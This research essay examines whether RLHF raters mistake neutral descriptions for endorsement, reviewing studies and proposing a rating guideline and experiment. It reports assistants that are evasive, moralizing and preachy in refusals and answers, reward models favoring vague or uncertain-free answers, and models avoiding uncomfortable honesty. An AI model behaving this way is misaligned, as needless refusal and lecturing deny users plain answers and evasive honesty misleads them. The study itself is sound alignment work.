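These raters may not have misread anything. Anthropic asked them to choose the more harmless reply, and "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be. Bai and colleagues mention a second possible cause, which is that HH-RLHF had workers pick the more harmful reply. Workers hardly ever pick a refusal as more harmful, so the refusal is recorded as the better reply even when the other reply does no harm.

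Anthropic later changed the instruction, telling raters that when two replies were similarly harmless, they should prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. But it used this instruction only in tests comparing finished assistants. The assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had learned from the older ratings, so raters were judging it by a standard that its training data didn't reflect.

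The assistant did worse under the new standard. Its lead in harmlessness over an assistant trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in Anthropic's earlier study. Its harmlessness score, which Anthropic calculated from raters' choices between pairs of replies, also began to fall late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive and that raters were now penalizing it for this. Scores from a model they had trained to predict how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4, support this explanation, because they showed the assistant continuing to become less harmful.

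The instruction may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic had previously recruited raters through Upwork and MTurk but ran the new tests with workers from Surge AI, and it had also improved the underlying language models. Still, the case suggests that raters' preference for evasive answers can depend heavily on what a developer asks them to do.

Anthropic's new instruction told raters to favor harmless replies that "explained the nature of the harm" over evasive ones. This would help the plain answer about child labor against the softened one, but not against the condemning one, since neither of those two is evasive and only the condemning one includes moral criticism. A rater who read the instruction as a general preference for explaining harm could choose the condemning answer without thinking that the plain one expressed approval.

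Some reward models trained on the older harmlessness ratings seem to have learned the preference for evasion. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) compared two small reward models with the same design, only one of which was trained on those ratings. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to change one quality at a time, and recorded how often the change reversed a reward model's choice. The model trained on the harmlessness ratings reversed its choice most often when the rewrite changed harmlessness, avoidance of the question, sensitivity or neutrality.

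One of their examples, about betting on dog fights, shows that the reward model had not learned a consistent moral rule. The model preferred a reply that avoided answering, but that reply's score fell below the competing reply's when it was rewritten to discuss dog fights more. The competing reply's score rose when it argued against the betting. These changes fit a preference for evasion and condemnation, but the first reply's score also rose when it became disrespectful to the user, and the competing reply's score rose when it gave details on how to spot a winning dog.

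Making a preferred answer less neutral often made it lose the comparison, which is some evidence against a general penalty on neutral answers. But the test used prompts from the harmlessness data, where a less neutral answer could side with the harm. Jiang and colleagues did not test neutral descriptions of unpleasant facts separately.

### Words of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements higher than statements that expressed certainty or doubt. They gave the model questions about the capitals of countries, along with replies that used common phrases of each kind. Plain statements such as "It's" averaged 4.03. Phrases that strengthened the claim, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", averaged 0.82, and phrases that weakened it, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", averaged −1.86.

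Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened replies means that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Raters' actual preferences were much closer to even. In the datasets behind the reward model, words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs, weakened texts won 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may therefore have exaggerated raters' mild dislike of hedging. The test was also extreme, since a phrase of doubt makes up most of a reply about a capital city but only a small part of a typical chatbot answer.

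Training seems to have pushed assistants toward expressing certainty too. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the original models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. This counts against the idea that preference ratings generally teach models to hedge.

This evidence counts less against the idea that raters and reward models favor hedging on unpleasant subjects. People are unlikely to read a plain statement of Mauritania's capital as approval of anything. A rater could dislike hedging on such questions and still prefer "household finances can sometimes play a part" to a blunt statement that poor families need a child's wage. Testing that would require the same comparison of plain and hedged statements on morally charged subjects.

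Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an assistant's answers to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatically confident ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the answers that expressed uncertainty. Readers evidently treat such hedges as a warning. If raters dislike doubt and mark down the justified hedge in the plain version, that parents "may expect little return" from school, training could remove a qualification that makes the answer more accurate.

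### Vague answers that sound confident

The softened version about child labor is vague as well as doubtful, and reward models score vagueness differently from doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to write pairs of answers to 100 questions, nearly all about research on language technology. One answer in each pair was vague, touching on many aspects of the subject without explaining any, and the other was about as long but went into more depth. Four reward models gave the vague answer the higher score about 61% of the time.

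Human raters chose the vague answer less than half the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. But the raters were three of the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew the field well enough to notice missing detail, and they presumably knew what the experiment was about. Crowdworkers reading about the economics of child labor might not notice as much.

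These results and those of Zhou and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because one experiment tested doubt and the other tested vagueness, though both can be called hedging. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a specific answer expressed with doubt. One of the vague answers calls its subject "a multifaceted research area" and lists broad headings such as ongoing challenges and diverse applications, with no sign of doubt. A reward model can penalize the first kind of answer and reward the second. The studies also used different reward models, which could account for part of the difference.

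The hedges "can sometimes" and "may" would probably lower the softened version's score, and the broad phrase "many complex factors" might raise it. If so, training would favor something closer to "Child labor is a multifaceted issue shaped by economic, social and cultural forces." That sentence sounds informed and expresses no doubt, but it leaves out the actual reasons.

Reward models may not have learned to favor vague answers from raters. People in the experiment mostly preferred specific answers, and the link between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in a sample of the training data. The researchers suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties in training because they are harder to prove false. The three language models they used as judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also favored vague answers more than people did. A developer whose assistant turns vague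 on painful subjects might therefore retrain its raters when the problem is in its reward model or AI judges.

### Moral judgment in refusals

Moralizing is easiest to find in refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The models refused 77% of the time. The researchers then had another language model label the features of each refusal, after checking its labels against those of human annotators.

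Thirteen of the 16 models took what the researchers call a negative stance in 55% to 91% of their refusals, presenting the request or the intention behind it as wrong. No model hedged its refusals. The table shows how often several models took a negative stance, justified the refusal on ethical grounds, or apologized.

| Model | Negative stance | Ethical justification | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
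| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 61% | 87% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88% | 89% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 75% | 4% |

A refusal can take a negative stance without moralizing. The negative-stance label applies when a model calls a request harmful or illegal, and someone who has been refused may well want to know why. Anthropic had trained its assistant to explain its objections because it considered unexplained refusals evasive. Much of what Li and colleagues counted could be the intended result of such policies.

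Some of this moralizing is harder to defend. About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category still presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude toward people in distress. One version of Qwen3-32B added a general moral principle, such as that everyone deserves respect, to a quarter of its refusals. A model could decline to give dangerous details to a user in crisis without judging their morals.

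Raters' tendency to mistake description for approval doesn't easily explain the change in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o nearly always apologized and gave no reason, while GPT-5.3 usually gave an ethical reason and hardly ever apologized. That tendency probably didn't change so much between the two models. A change in OpenAI's policy or training methods is a more plausible explanation, though Li and colleagues did not test any explanation. They also used only harmful requests, so their figures don't measure how often a model would condemn child labor when a user asks about its causes.

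### Moral commentary nobody asked for

Few published figures cover moral commentary in ordinary answers, and developers' reports are imprecise. In its announcement of *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged complaints that the previous model could be "preachy", especially on sensitive topics. It said it had toned down "moralizing preambles" but gave no figures for them. In its example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model begins with a long explanation of what it can't safely calculate, while the newer one starts with the physics. The older model's preamble is defensive but doesn't judge archery or the user, so it is closer to a safety disclaimer than to a condemnation of child labor.

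This is apparently the same GPT-5.3 that took a negative stance in 61% of its refusals. A developer can evidently reduce lecturing in a model's answers while the model still condemns the requests it refuses, so a measurement of one predicts the other poorly.

Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It found slightly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but because the measure combines three faults, moralizing itself may not have increased. Sonnet 5 was also markedly less sycophantic. Perhaps training a model to agree less with users also makes it more likely to scold them, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

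Models vary in how readily they judge, even when users ask them to. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) examined four models' replies to people who wanted a moral verdict on an everyday situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion about 65% of the time. The other three more often offered perspectives or practical suggestions without a verdict. All four expressed uncertainty in more than half of their replies, whereas the models that Li and colleagues studied expressed none in their refusals. How much a model hedges or judges seems to depend greatly on what the user asks for.

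None of these measurements covers the most relevant case, a factual question about something bad. To find out how often current assistants add a moral judgment to their answers, someone would have to ask them many such questions and count. Without that count, it isn't clear that moralizing in these answers is a widespread habit that endorsement misreading would need to explain.

### Other ways to produce the same behavior

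Even if assistants often condemn what they describe, human raters may not be responsible. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant with human ratings of helpfulness but not of harmlessness. A language model judged harmlessness instead, by comparing pairs of replies against 16 written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it could become overly harsh or formulaic.

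For example, a tester asked the assistant whether white people are superior to other races. It called the idea "completely false and deeply harmful", which answers the question because the question was about a moral and factual claim. But it also told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. It responded to most attempts to provoke it with similar reassurance. No human rater had chosen these sentences as the more harmless ones.

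The written principles could have encouraged this tone. One was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A model applying it to the four versions about child labor might well choose the condemning one, because an explicit moral judgment is easy to recognize as ethical. When Anthropic reworded its principles to discourage accusatory replies, the assistant's behavior seemed to improve, but Bai and colleagues judged this by reading examples instead of measuring it.

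AI judges were also overconfident. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing between replies, it almost always assigned one a probability close to 0% or 100%, and training on those figures made the assistant's replies more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Overconfident grading could therefore exaggerate a slight preference for moral language, even if no one misread a reply.

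Models can also learn to moralize from example answers, before they are trained on ratings. In the first stage of its method, Anthropic had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies, then trained the assistant to imitate the rewrites. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. In its rewritten reply, the model calls this an invasion of privacy and says "I strongly advise against it." The company produced such rewrites for more than 180,000 prompts. An assistant that has imitated many of them will tend to add moral judgments even before preference training, which can then amplify the habit even if raters favor it only slightly.

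Raters' preference for answers that agree with them may also play a part, but the evidence is mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. These figures suggest that AI judges are the more likely source of a bias toward agreement. But the questions expressed a user's opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the human raters had not written them. The experiment therefore measured whether raters liked answers that agreed with someone else, which is different from liking answers that confirm their own moral views.

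Finished models may avoid telling people things they don't want to hear. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeatedly offered 20 models a choice between two questions and had them answer the one they picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was −310 Elo points, meaning that, all else being equal, a model would choose such a question over a baseline one only about 14% of the time. A high risk of causing harm had a smaller effect of −120 points, or about 33%.

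Wang and colleagues suspect that RLHF has made sycophancy less visible, so that models now avoid uncomfortable honesty instead of praising users. They could not test this because they had no models from before RLHF to compare. The models also labeled the questions themselves, and their labels agreed only moderately. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to respond to the question it gets. A model that avoids a question when another is available would not necessarily answer it evasively.

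The result fits poorly with endorsement misreading. An answer about why families send children to work is unpleasant, but it isn't unwelcome to a student who needs to know. The models also strongly avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgment and explained concepts much more readily. If training had made them favor condemnation in general, one would expect them to favor questions that call for it. Training could still have taught them to add condemnations that nobody disputes, such as a sentence against child labor, while avoiding moral questions on which users disagree.

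## What rating guidelines could separate describing from endorsing?

If raters mistake descriptions for approval, the simplest remedy may be to change the questions developers ask them. A guideline could have raters judge whether each answer is accurate and whether it takes a position before they say which answer is better. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces the mistake. Related experiments suggest that raters agree more when questions are specific, but also that people find more faults when asked about features than when asked for a verdict, so splitting one question into several could make the problem worse.

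### One question or many rules

DeepMind used both kinds of question to train Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and can cite web pages (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw one of 23 rules, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. One rule forbids claiming to have opinions or feelings, another forbids endorsing conspiracy theories, and a third requires the chatbot to address the user's question clearly.

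A rater asked only which reply is best can have any reason, including a misreading, for choosing the reply that condemns child labor over the one that only describes it. DeepMind's general rule against harm protects the plain description even less, because it forbids statements "that could be considered harmful", and a rater can easily imagine someone who would consider the description harmful.

The plain version does better under the specific rules. On a natural reading it breaks none of them, though a rater might take "many poor families" for a harmful generalization about a group. The softened version fails to address the question clearly. The condemning version may break the rule against opinions, depending on whether "child labor is wrong" counts as claiming to have one. The approving version reveals a gap in the rules, which mention endorsements only of conspiracy theories.

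Glaese and colleagues compared specific rules with the general one by collecting 1,078 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot, then having other raters re-judge them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. A model that checked conversations against one rule at a time also detected violations better than a model that judged safety in general, although both learned from the same ratings.

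But raters agreed much less about some of the subtler rules, such as one against microaggressions, which the researchers define as statements that communicate bias in subtle ways. Deciding whether an answer quietly approves of child labor is similar, so a specific question about approval might produce as much disagreement as a vague question about harm.

Asking raters about each rule separately also leaves their overall preference in the reward. Sparrow's training reward adds the average of its rule scores to a score based on which replies raters liked best. If raters like condemnation, the preference score will still reward it, and a rule against opinions is only one of many in the average. Separate questions would help only if they changed raters' overall choices or if the developer gave the relevant rule much more weight.

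### What developers want from their models

Developers' published principles could also supply a guideline, although they are mostly addressed to the model. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec favor plain answers to many uncomfortable requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that users could ask for help starting a tobacco company without getting moral judgment or unprompted ethical questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents this openness as intellectual freedom, the ability to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it makes most of its instructions easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

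The October 2026 revision is more abstract. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is based on five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values favor the plain version, which gives readers the reasons and lets them draw their own moral conclusions.

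A rater could still use the same document to defend the condemning version. Newsroom America describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The children are certainly affected, and deploring child labor is a social norm. But Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. That is a reason not to add a moral lesson on the assumption that a student who asked about causes needs one. A rater with only the five values could reasonably choose either version, so a guideline would also need a concrete rule, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule that factual questions should get evidence-based answers.

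Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the contrast. A rater who is asked whether an answer shows good character might treat an explicit condemnation as proof of it, and see no such proof in an answer that only describes. Another rater might admire the second answer's restraint. A developer who wanted raters to judge character would therefore have to tell them how a decent person answers a question about causes.

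### Criteria that raters have to interpret

When a criterion is vague, raters have to decide what it means as they go. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled preference on such questions and construct one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. *Helpful* could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater looking for information would probably be content with a plain description, while one looking for emotional support might find it cold.

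The same person can also interpret an answer differently at different times. In PRISM, an annotator twice rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 points the first time and 54 the second. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rater might respond similarly to a neutral answer about child labor, although nobody recorded what stance the annotator thought the PRISM answer took.

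The wording of a request can also change how harmful raters think it is. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

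The researchers then removed the less consistent annotators, which reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who kept only consistent raters might end up with stricter ones, who could judge plain descriptions of unpleasant subjects more harshly.

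A rater who takes every neutral answer for approval is consistent but inaccurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who consistently apply their own interpretation of a criterion. They didn't vary the wording of any guideline, so their claim that vague criteria cause constructed preferences rests on older research into judgment and decision-making. Still, the claim gives developers a reason to define approval for raters before asking about it.

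### Reporting a feature and finding a fault

Clear definitions don't guarantee that specific questions will produce the same verdict as a general one. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules, covering office clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. For the dogs, some participants said whether a photographed animal had each of three features, such as being large, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Other participants read the rule itself and said whether the dog broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same answer.

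Labels based on the feature questions showed more violations in all four settings. The difference was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, but less than 8 points for clothes and comments. Few individual comments received significantly different labels under the two methods, so the effect may be small for text. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on the answers about features, the models also predicted too many violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

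Suppose a developer asks raters whether an answer shows approval, and automatically lowers its score if they say yes. By analogy, raters may report approval more often than they would have marked the answer down for it, so plain descriptions could score lower than they would under a single overall question. The developer should therefore ask for the overall judgment directly instead of calculating it from raters' responses to other questions.

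Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict could hurt somebody. Raters may feel less need to be lenient toward a chatbot, in which case their answers to the two kinds of question would differ less. The study also deliberately excluded features that depend on a person's intentions. Whether a writer approves of child labor depends on the writer's intentions, so the study can't show how raters would answer that question.

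The order of the questions may not matter much. In a check on part of their data, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who gave their verdict before identifying the features and those who gave it after. But they also cite a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that the defendant committed the act. Guideline writers can't rely on order alone to make raters more careful.

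### A draft guideline

The following guideline is a proposal for comparing two responses. Raters would answer the first two questions for each response and the others once.

1. Is each factual claim accurate? Judge the claim even if you find the fact unpleasant, and say so if you can't tell.
2. Does the response approve of what it describes, disapprove of it, or take no position? Copy out the words that show approval or disapproval. If you can't find any, choose "no position". Explaining why people do something is not approving of it.
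3. Did the user ask for a moral judgment?
4. Which response is better overall, and why? Taking no position is never a fault in itself.

Raters need sources to answer the first question, since few of them know the economics of child labor. DeepMind showed Sparrow's raters the web text behind an answer and had them mark whether the answer was plausible and supported before they chose the best reply. Even with sources, moral disapproval could affect the accuracy ratings, as it may have when Cao and colleagues asked people to evaluate a statement about surgeons.

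The second question asks raters to copy the words that show approval because a rater who inferred approval only from a missing condemnation will have nothing to copy. An experiment by Holmes and colleagues gives this a little indirect support. They tested statements comparing girls and boys at math, and the wording had less influence on readers who picked it out as important. The definition and some worked examples should also help, since similar additions greatly reduced GPT-4's errors in labeling counterspeech, though people may respond to them differently.

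The table shows how the guideline applies to the four versions. Nobody asked for a moral judgment in the running example, so the answer to the third question is always no.

| Version | Accurate? | Position, and the words that show it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | None | Answers the question, with no penalty for its neutrality |
| Condemning | Yes | Disapproves: "Child labor is wrong" | Answers the question equally well and adds a judgment |
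| Softened | Yes, but it claims very little | None | Worse than the plain version, because it leaves out the reasons |
| Approving | The reasons are accurate, but the claim that work "teaches children responsibility" needs evidence | Approves: "a sensible choice" | Worse than the plain version, because it adds unrequested advocacy and a doubtful claim |

The guideline leaves open whether raters should prefer the plain version or the condemning one. It forbids penalizing neutrality but not rewarding a response for stating a shared value, which has the same effect on the ratings. A developer could prevent this by adding that an unrequested moral judgment is never a merit in itself. Raters would then decide on other grounds, such as length. If the developer considers moralizing a fault, it has to tell raters so, and they should then prefer the plain version.

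The answer to the third question changes what counts as a complete response. If a user asks whether it is wrong to send a child to work, a list of economic reasons doesn't answer the question. A rater can mark the response down for this omission without treating neutrality as a fault. The standard for a good answer then depends on the developer's policy.

### Hard cases

Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in OpenAI's document for teaching little about difficult cases, because in each one several considerations support the same answer. The four versions about child labor have the same weakness as training material. The approving version, for instance, states its approval openly, so raters would learn little from identifying it.

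Answers that use only true facts but select them to favor one side are harder to rate. If a user asks how child labor affects children, an answer could describe three former child workers who became successful and never mention lost schooling or injuries. Every claim would be accurate, and a rater might find no approving words to copy, yet most readers would think the answer approves of child labor. The guideline could offer a fourth option, "implied", but raters who mistake plain descriptions for endorsements would choose it for those too. One compromise is to accept "implied" only if the rater names a relevant fact that the answer leaves out. A missing condemnation wouldn't qualify because it isn't a fact.

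In the running example, both the plain version and the condemning version omit the employers who seek out child workers, so the omission gives a rater no reason to prefer either. Every short answer leaves something out, so raters would need to consider only omissions that would change the user's understanding.

Loaded words cause a different problem, because raters can quote the same words and still disagree about what they show. A rater might quote "keeps the household going" as evidence that the writer approves of child labor. The guideline could have raters try a more neutral phrase and check whether any information is lost. "Keeps the household going" would pass, because "adds to the household's income" would hide the family's dependence on the money. But if an answer calls a child's job "character-building", replacing this with "paid" removes mainly the praise. Some words both judge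 and describe. Calling a job *exploitation*, for example, condemns the employer but can also accurately report that the employer takes unfair advantage of children.

Some questions contain an endorsement, such as "Why is it good for poor children to start working early?" An answer that only lists benefits accepts that premise, even if every benefit is real. Raters should check the premise like any other claim. A better answer could report what families gain from the work and what the children lose, and attribute the view that early work is good to the people who hold it. It needn't condemn anyone. But an answer that begins "Early work is good for poor children because" states the user's position as its own, and a rater can quote those words as evidence of endorsement.

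The guideline is probably least suited to a user in distress. Someone might write, "My parents sent me to work when I was nine. Why would they do that?" The plain version could be accurate and still be a poor reply. A rater would be right to prefer one that acknowledged how painful this may have been. That would express sympathy without necessarily judging the parents, and a user who loves them might not want to hear them condemned. Another user might badly need to hear that it shouldn't have happened, but not ask directly. The third question should therefore let raters answer "not directly, but the user seems to want one". Care, as Newsroom America describes OpenAI's use of the word, would support this attention to circumstances.

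### Costs

Under the guideline, raters make six judgments about each pair of responses instead of one, and they also have to copy words and explain their choice. When DeepMind had raters judge conversations again to compare rules, it limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue. A developer could save time by using the full form only for morally charged subjects, where raters are most likely to mistake description for endorsement. But those subjects can also be distressing, and a longer form would keep raters on upsetting material for longer, which could itself distort their choices if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right about strain.

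Some raters will fill in the form without thinking. They may learn to choose "no position" because it requires no quotation and is the quickest answer, even when a response plainly insinuates approval. Others may answer the first three questions correctly and then pick the condemning version out of habit. Training can reduce these errors. Sparrow's raters completed 5 to 10 practice tasks with explanations of the right answers, and Glaese and colleagues kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. For this guideline, the checks should include both plain descriptions and insinuations, so that nobody could pass by always giving the same answer.

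Training has limits, however. Even after these measures, Sparrow's raters agreed only moderately on the best reply (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44). Experts also misread answers. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion in which one of them objected that Sparrow had assumed a user was female. Another replied that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the first agreed. A rater working alone has nobody to make that correction, and paying raters to discuss their answers would cost more.

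Telling raters that neutrality is never a fault could also lead them to hide honest reactions or give other reasons for them. If a rater finds the plain version cold, many users may feel the same way, and a developer would want to know. The guideline would also change the preferences that the ratings are meant to measure, because raters who have just checked accuracy are likely to give it more weight. This is acceptable if the developer wants raters to apply its policy, but it is a serious drawback if the developer wants to learn what people like.

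Open questions can also catch problems that a form leaves out. When people in DeepMind's experiment tried to provoke harmful statements of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. So a developer should probably keep asking some raters only which answer is better, and invite them to say why in their own words.

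## What experiment would show whether raters make this mistake?

A guideline that separates describing from endorsing is worth adding only if raters do mistake descriptions for approval. An online experiment with about 750 raters could test whether they do. No one has run the experiment proposed below, and the results in its examples are invented. Raters would choose between plain and condemning answers, and the researchers would change what raters believe about the writer's attitude to see whether the raters' choices change too. The researchers could then score the same answers with reward models.

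### Materials

The researchers write the four versions for 40 questions. Half ask why something unpleasant happens, such as child labor, bribery or dog fighting. The other half ask why something nobody minds happens, such as companies holding their meetings in the morning. For that question, the condemning version might end, "Morning meetings are a bad habit, and no company should hold them." Few raters share that view, so if they still prefer that version, they probably just like answers that end with an opinion.

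The condemning version about child labor is 17 words longer than the plain one, and raters often favor longer answers. The plain version therefore needs a closing sentence too, without new facts or any attitude: "In short, low wages for adults and the cost of schooling both lead families to this decision." Matching lengths closely is feasible. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had people compare moral advice with more receptive rewrites of it. On average, the rewrites were 6.5 words longer than the original for human-written advice and less than one word shorter for advice by language models.

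Someone who knows each subject should check the facts in every version. The approving version says that working teaches children responsibility, which is doubtful, so raters could reject it as inaccurate. A safer ending would be "For these families it is a sensible choice, and nobody should try to stop them making it."

Other readers should check that each closing sentence conveys what it was written to convey. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), five annotators rated pairs of phrases that differed in one edit, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators gave it the intended category, such as moral or descriptive. The same rule would work here if the readers saw only the closing sentences. If they saw whole answers, and the experimenters dropped every plain answer that sounded approving, the experiment would lose the cases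 it is meant to study.

Raters might also miss the closing sentence. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot replies, moving the mouse over blurred text to reveal it. They rarely skipped the beginning of a reply but often skipped the end, especially in replies they rejected. Those replies averaged at least 130 words and the plain version here has fewer than 60, so the problem should be smaller. As a precaution, half of the answers could open with the sentence that differs.

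### What the raters do

Each rater in the main group compares the plain and condemning versions for all 20 unpleasant subjects and judges ten pairs on neutral subjects, in random order. Some of the neutral pairs use the softened or approving version, so that raters don't see the same contrast every time. Raters who have read 20 condemnations may still guess the experiment's purpose, so the researchers should also analyze each rater's first five choices separately.

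After the last choice, raters return to six of the pairs and answer three questions about each answer:

1. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the writer approves of what the answer describes?
2. How accurate is the answer?
3. How likely is it that someone would use the answer to excuse or commit harm?

Raters can use the 0-to-100 scale to report a slight suspicion that a yes-or-no question would miss. Each rater also answers these questions about two approving versions, which shows whether they use the scale as intended.

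The researchers assign four conditions at random.

| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Choose the more helpful answer, or the same with the draft guideline's definition of approval |
| Supposed writer | An AI assistant, an encyclopedia or a person |
| Question about approval | Before each choice, or after all of them |
| Note under the plain version | Says that the answer takes no position, or says something irrelevant |

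The instructions leave out the draft guideline's rule that taking no position is never a fault. That rule practically tells raters what to choose, so a change in their choices might only show that they obeyed it.

The question about approval has to come before every choice or after all of them. If it came after each choice, raters would look for approval from the second pair onward. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) reports that the order of such questions can change conclusions about why a treatment works, even when its measured effect stays similar. It recommends randomizing the order in most cases.

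The neutral note might read, "This answer reports causes and takes no position on whether child labor is acceptable." The note should come from the researchers, because Silver and Shaw found that people tend to distrust a speaker who declines to take a side. The condemning version always has an irrelevant note of about the same length, so that a note alone doesn't make an answer stand out.

A separate group of 160 raters makes two other comparisons on the unpleasant subjects. They compare the plain version with the softened one, and the condemning version with a fuller one that ends with a relevant fact in place of the summary: "Some employers also seek out children because they can pay them less than they pay adults."

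### What each explanation predicts

If raters chose the condemning version 60% of the time, that alone wouldn't show that they misread the plain version. There are at least four other reasons to choose the condemning one, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Why raters choose the condemning version | What else should happen | Effect of the neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| They take the plain version for approval | The plain version loses most often where raters think its writer approves | The condemning version loses much of its lead |
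| They like to see a shared moral view stated | The condemning version wins even among raters who see no chance of approval | Little change |
| They find the subject distressing | The softened version beats the plain one | Little change |
| They fear that someone will misuse the answer | The condemning version leads most where raters see a high risk, and they rate it as safer | Little change |
| They find the plain version one-sided | The fuller version does better against the condemning one than the plain version does | Little change |

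Several of these patterns could appear together. If the note cuts the condemning version's share from 60% to 55%, and most raters who see no chance of approval still prefer that version, then misreading and a preference for moral statements probably both contribute.

The accuracy ratings are harder to interpret. Raters may call the plain version less accurate because they find it one-sided or because they morally disapprove of it, as apparently happened when Cao and colleagues asked about surgeons. The fuller version tests one-sidedness better because it adds a missing fact without condemning anything.

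Raters who expect people, but not encyclopedias, to condemn what they describe should suspect approval more when they think a person wrote the text. If they mistake description for endorsement, they should then also prefer the condemning version by a wider margin for a person than for an encyclopedia. But raters who simply like moral statements might show the same pattern, since few people want an encyclopedia to moralize. The wider margin is evidence of the mistake only if raters also rate the person as more approving than the encyclopedia.

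### Why asking about approval isn't enough

A cheaper experiment would drop the note, ask raters whether the writer approves, and use mediation analysis to estimate how much of their preference comes from that belief. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) gives an example from farming, in which soil fumigants increase oat yields and researchers want to know whether they do so by reducing eelworms. Researchers can randomly assign fumigants to fields, but they can't assign how many eelworms survive. Better soil might separately reduce eelworms and increase oat yields.

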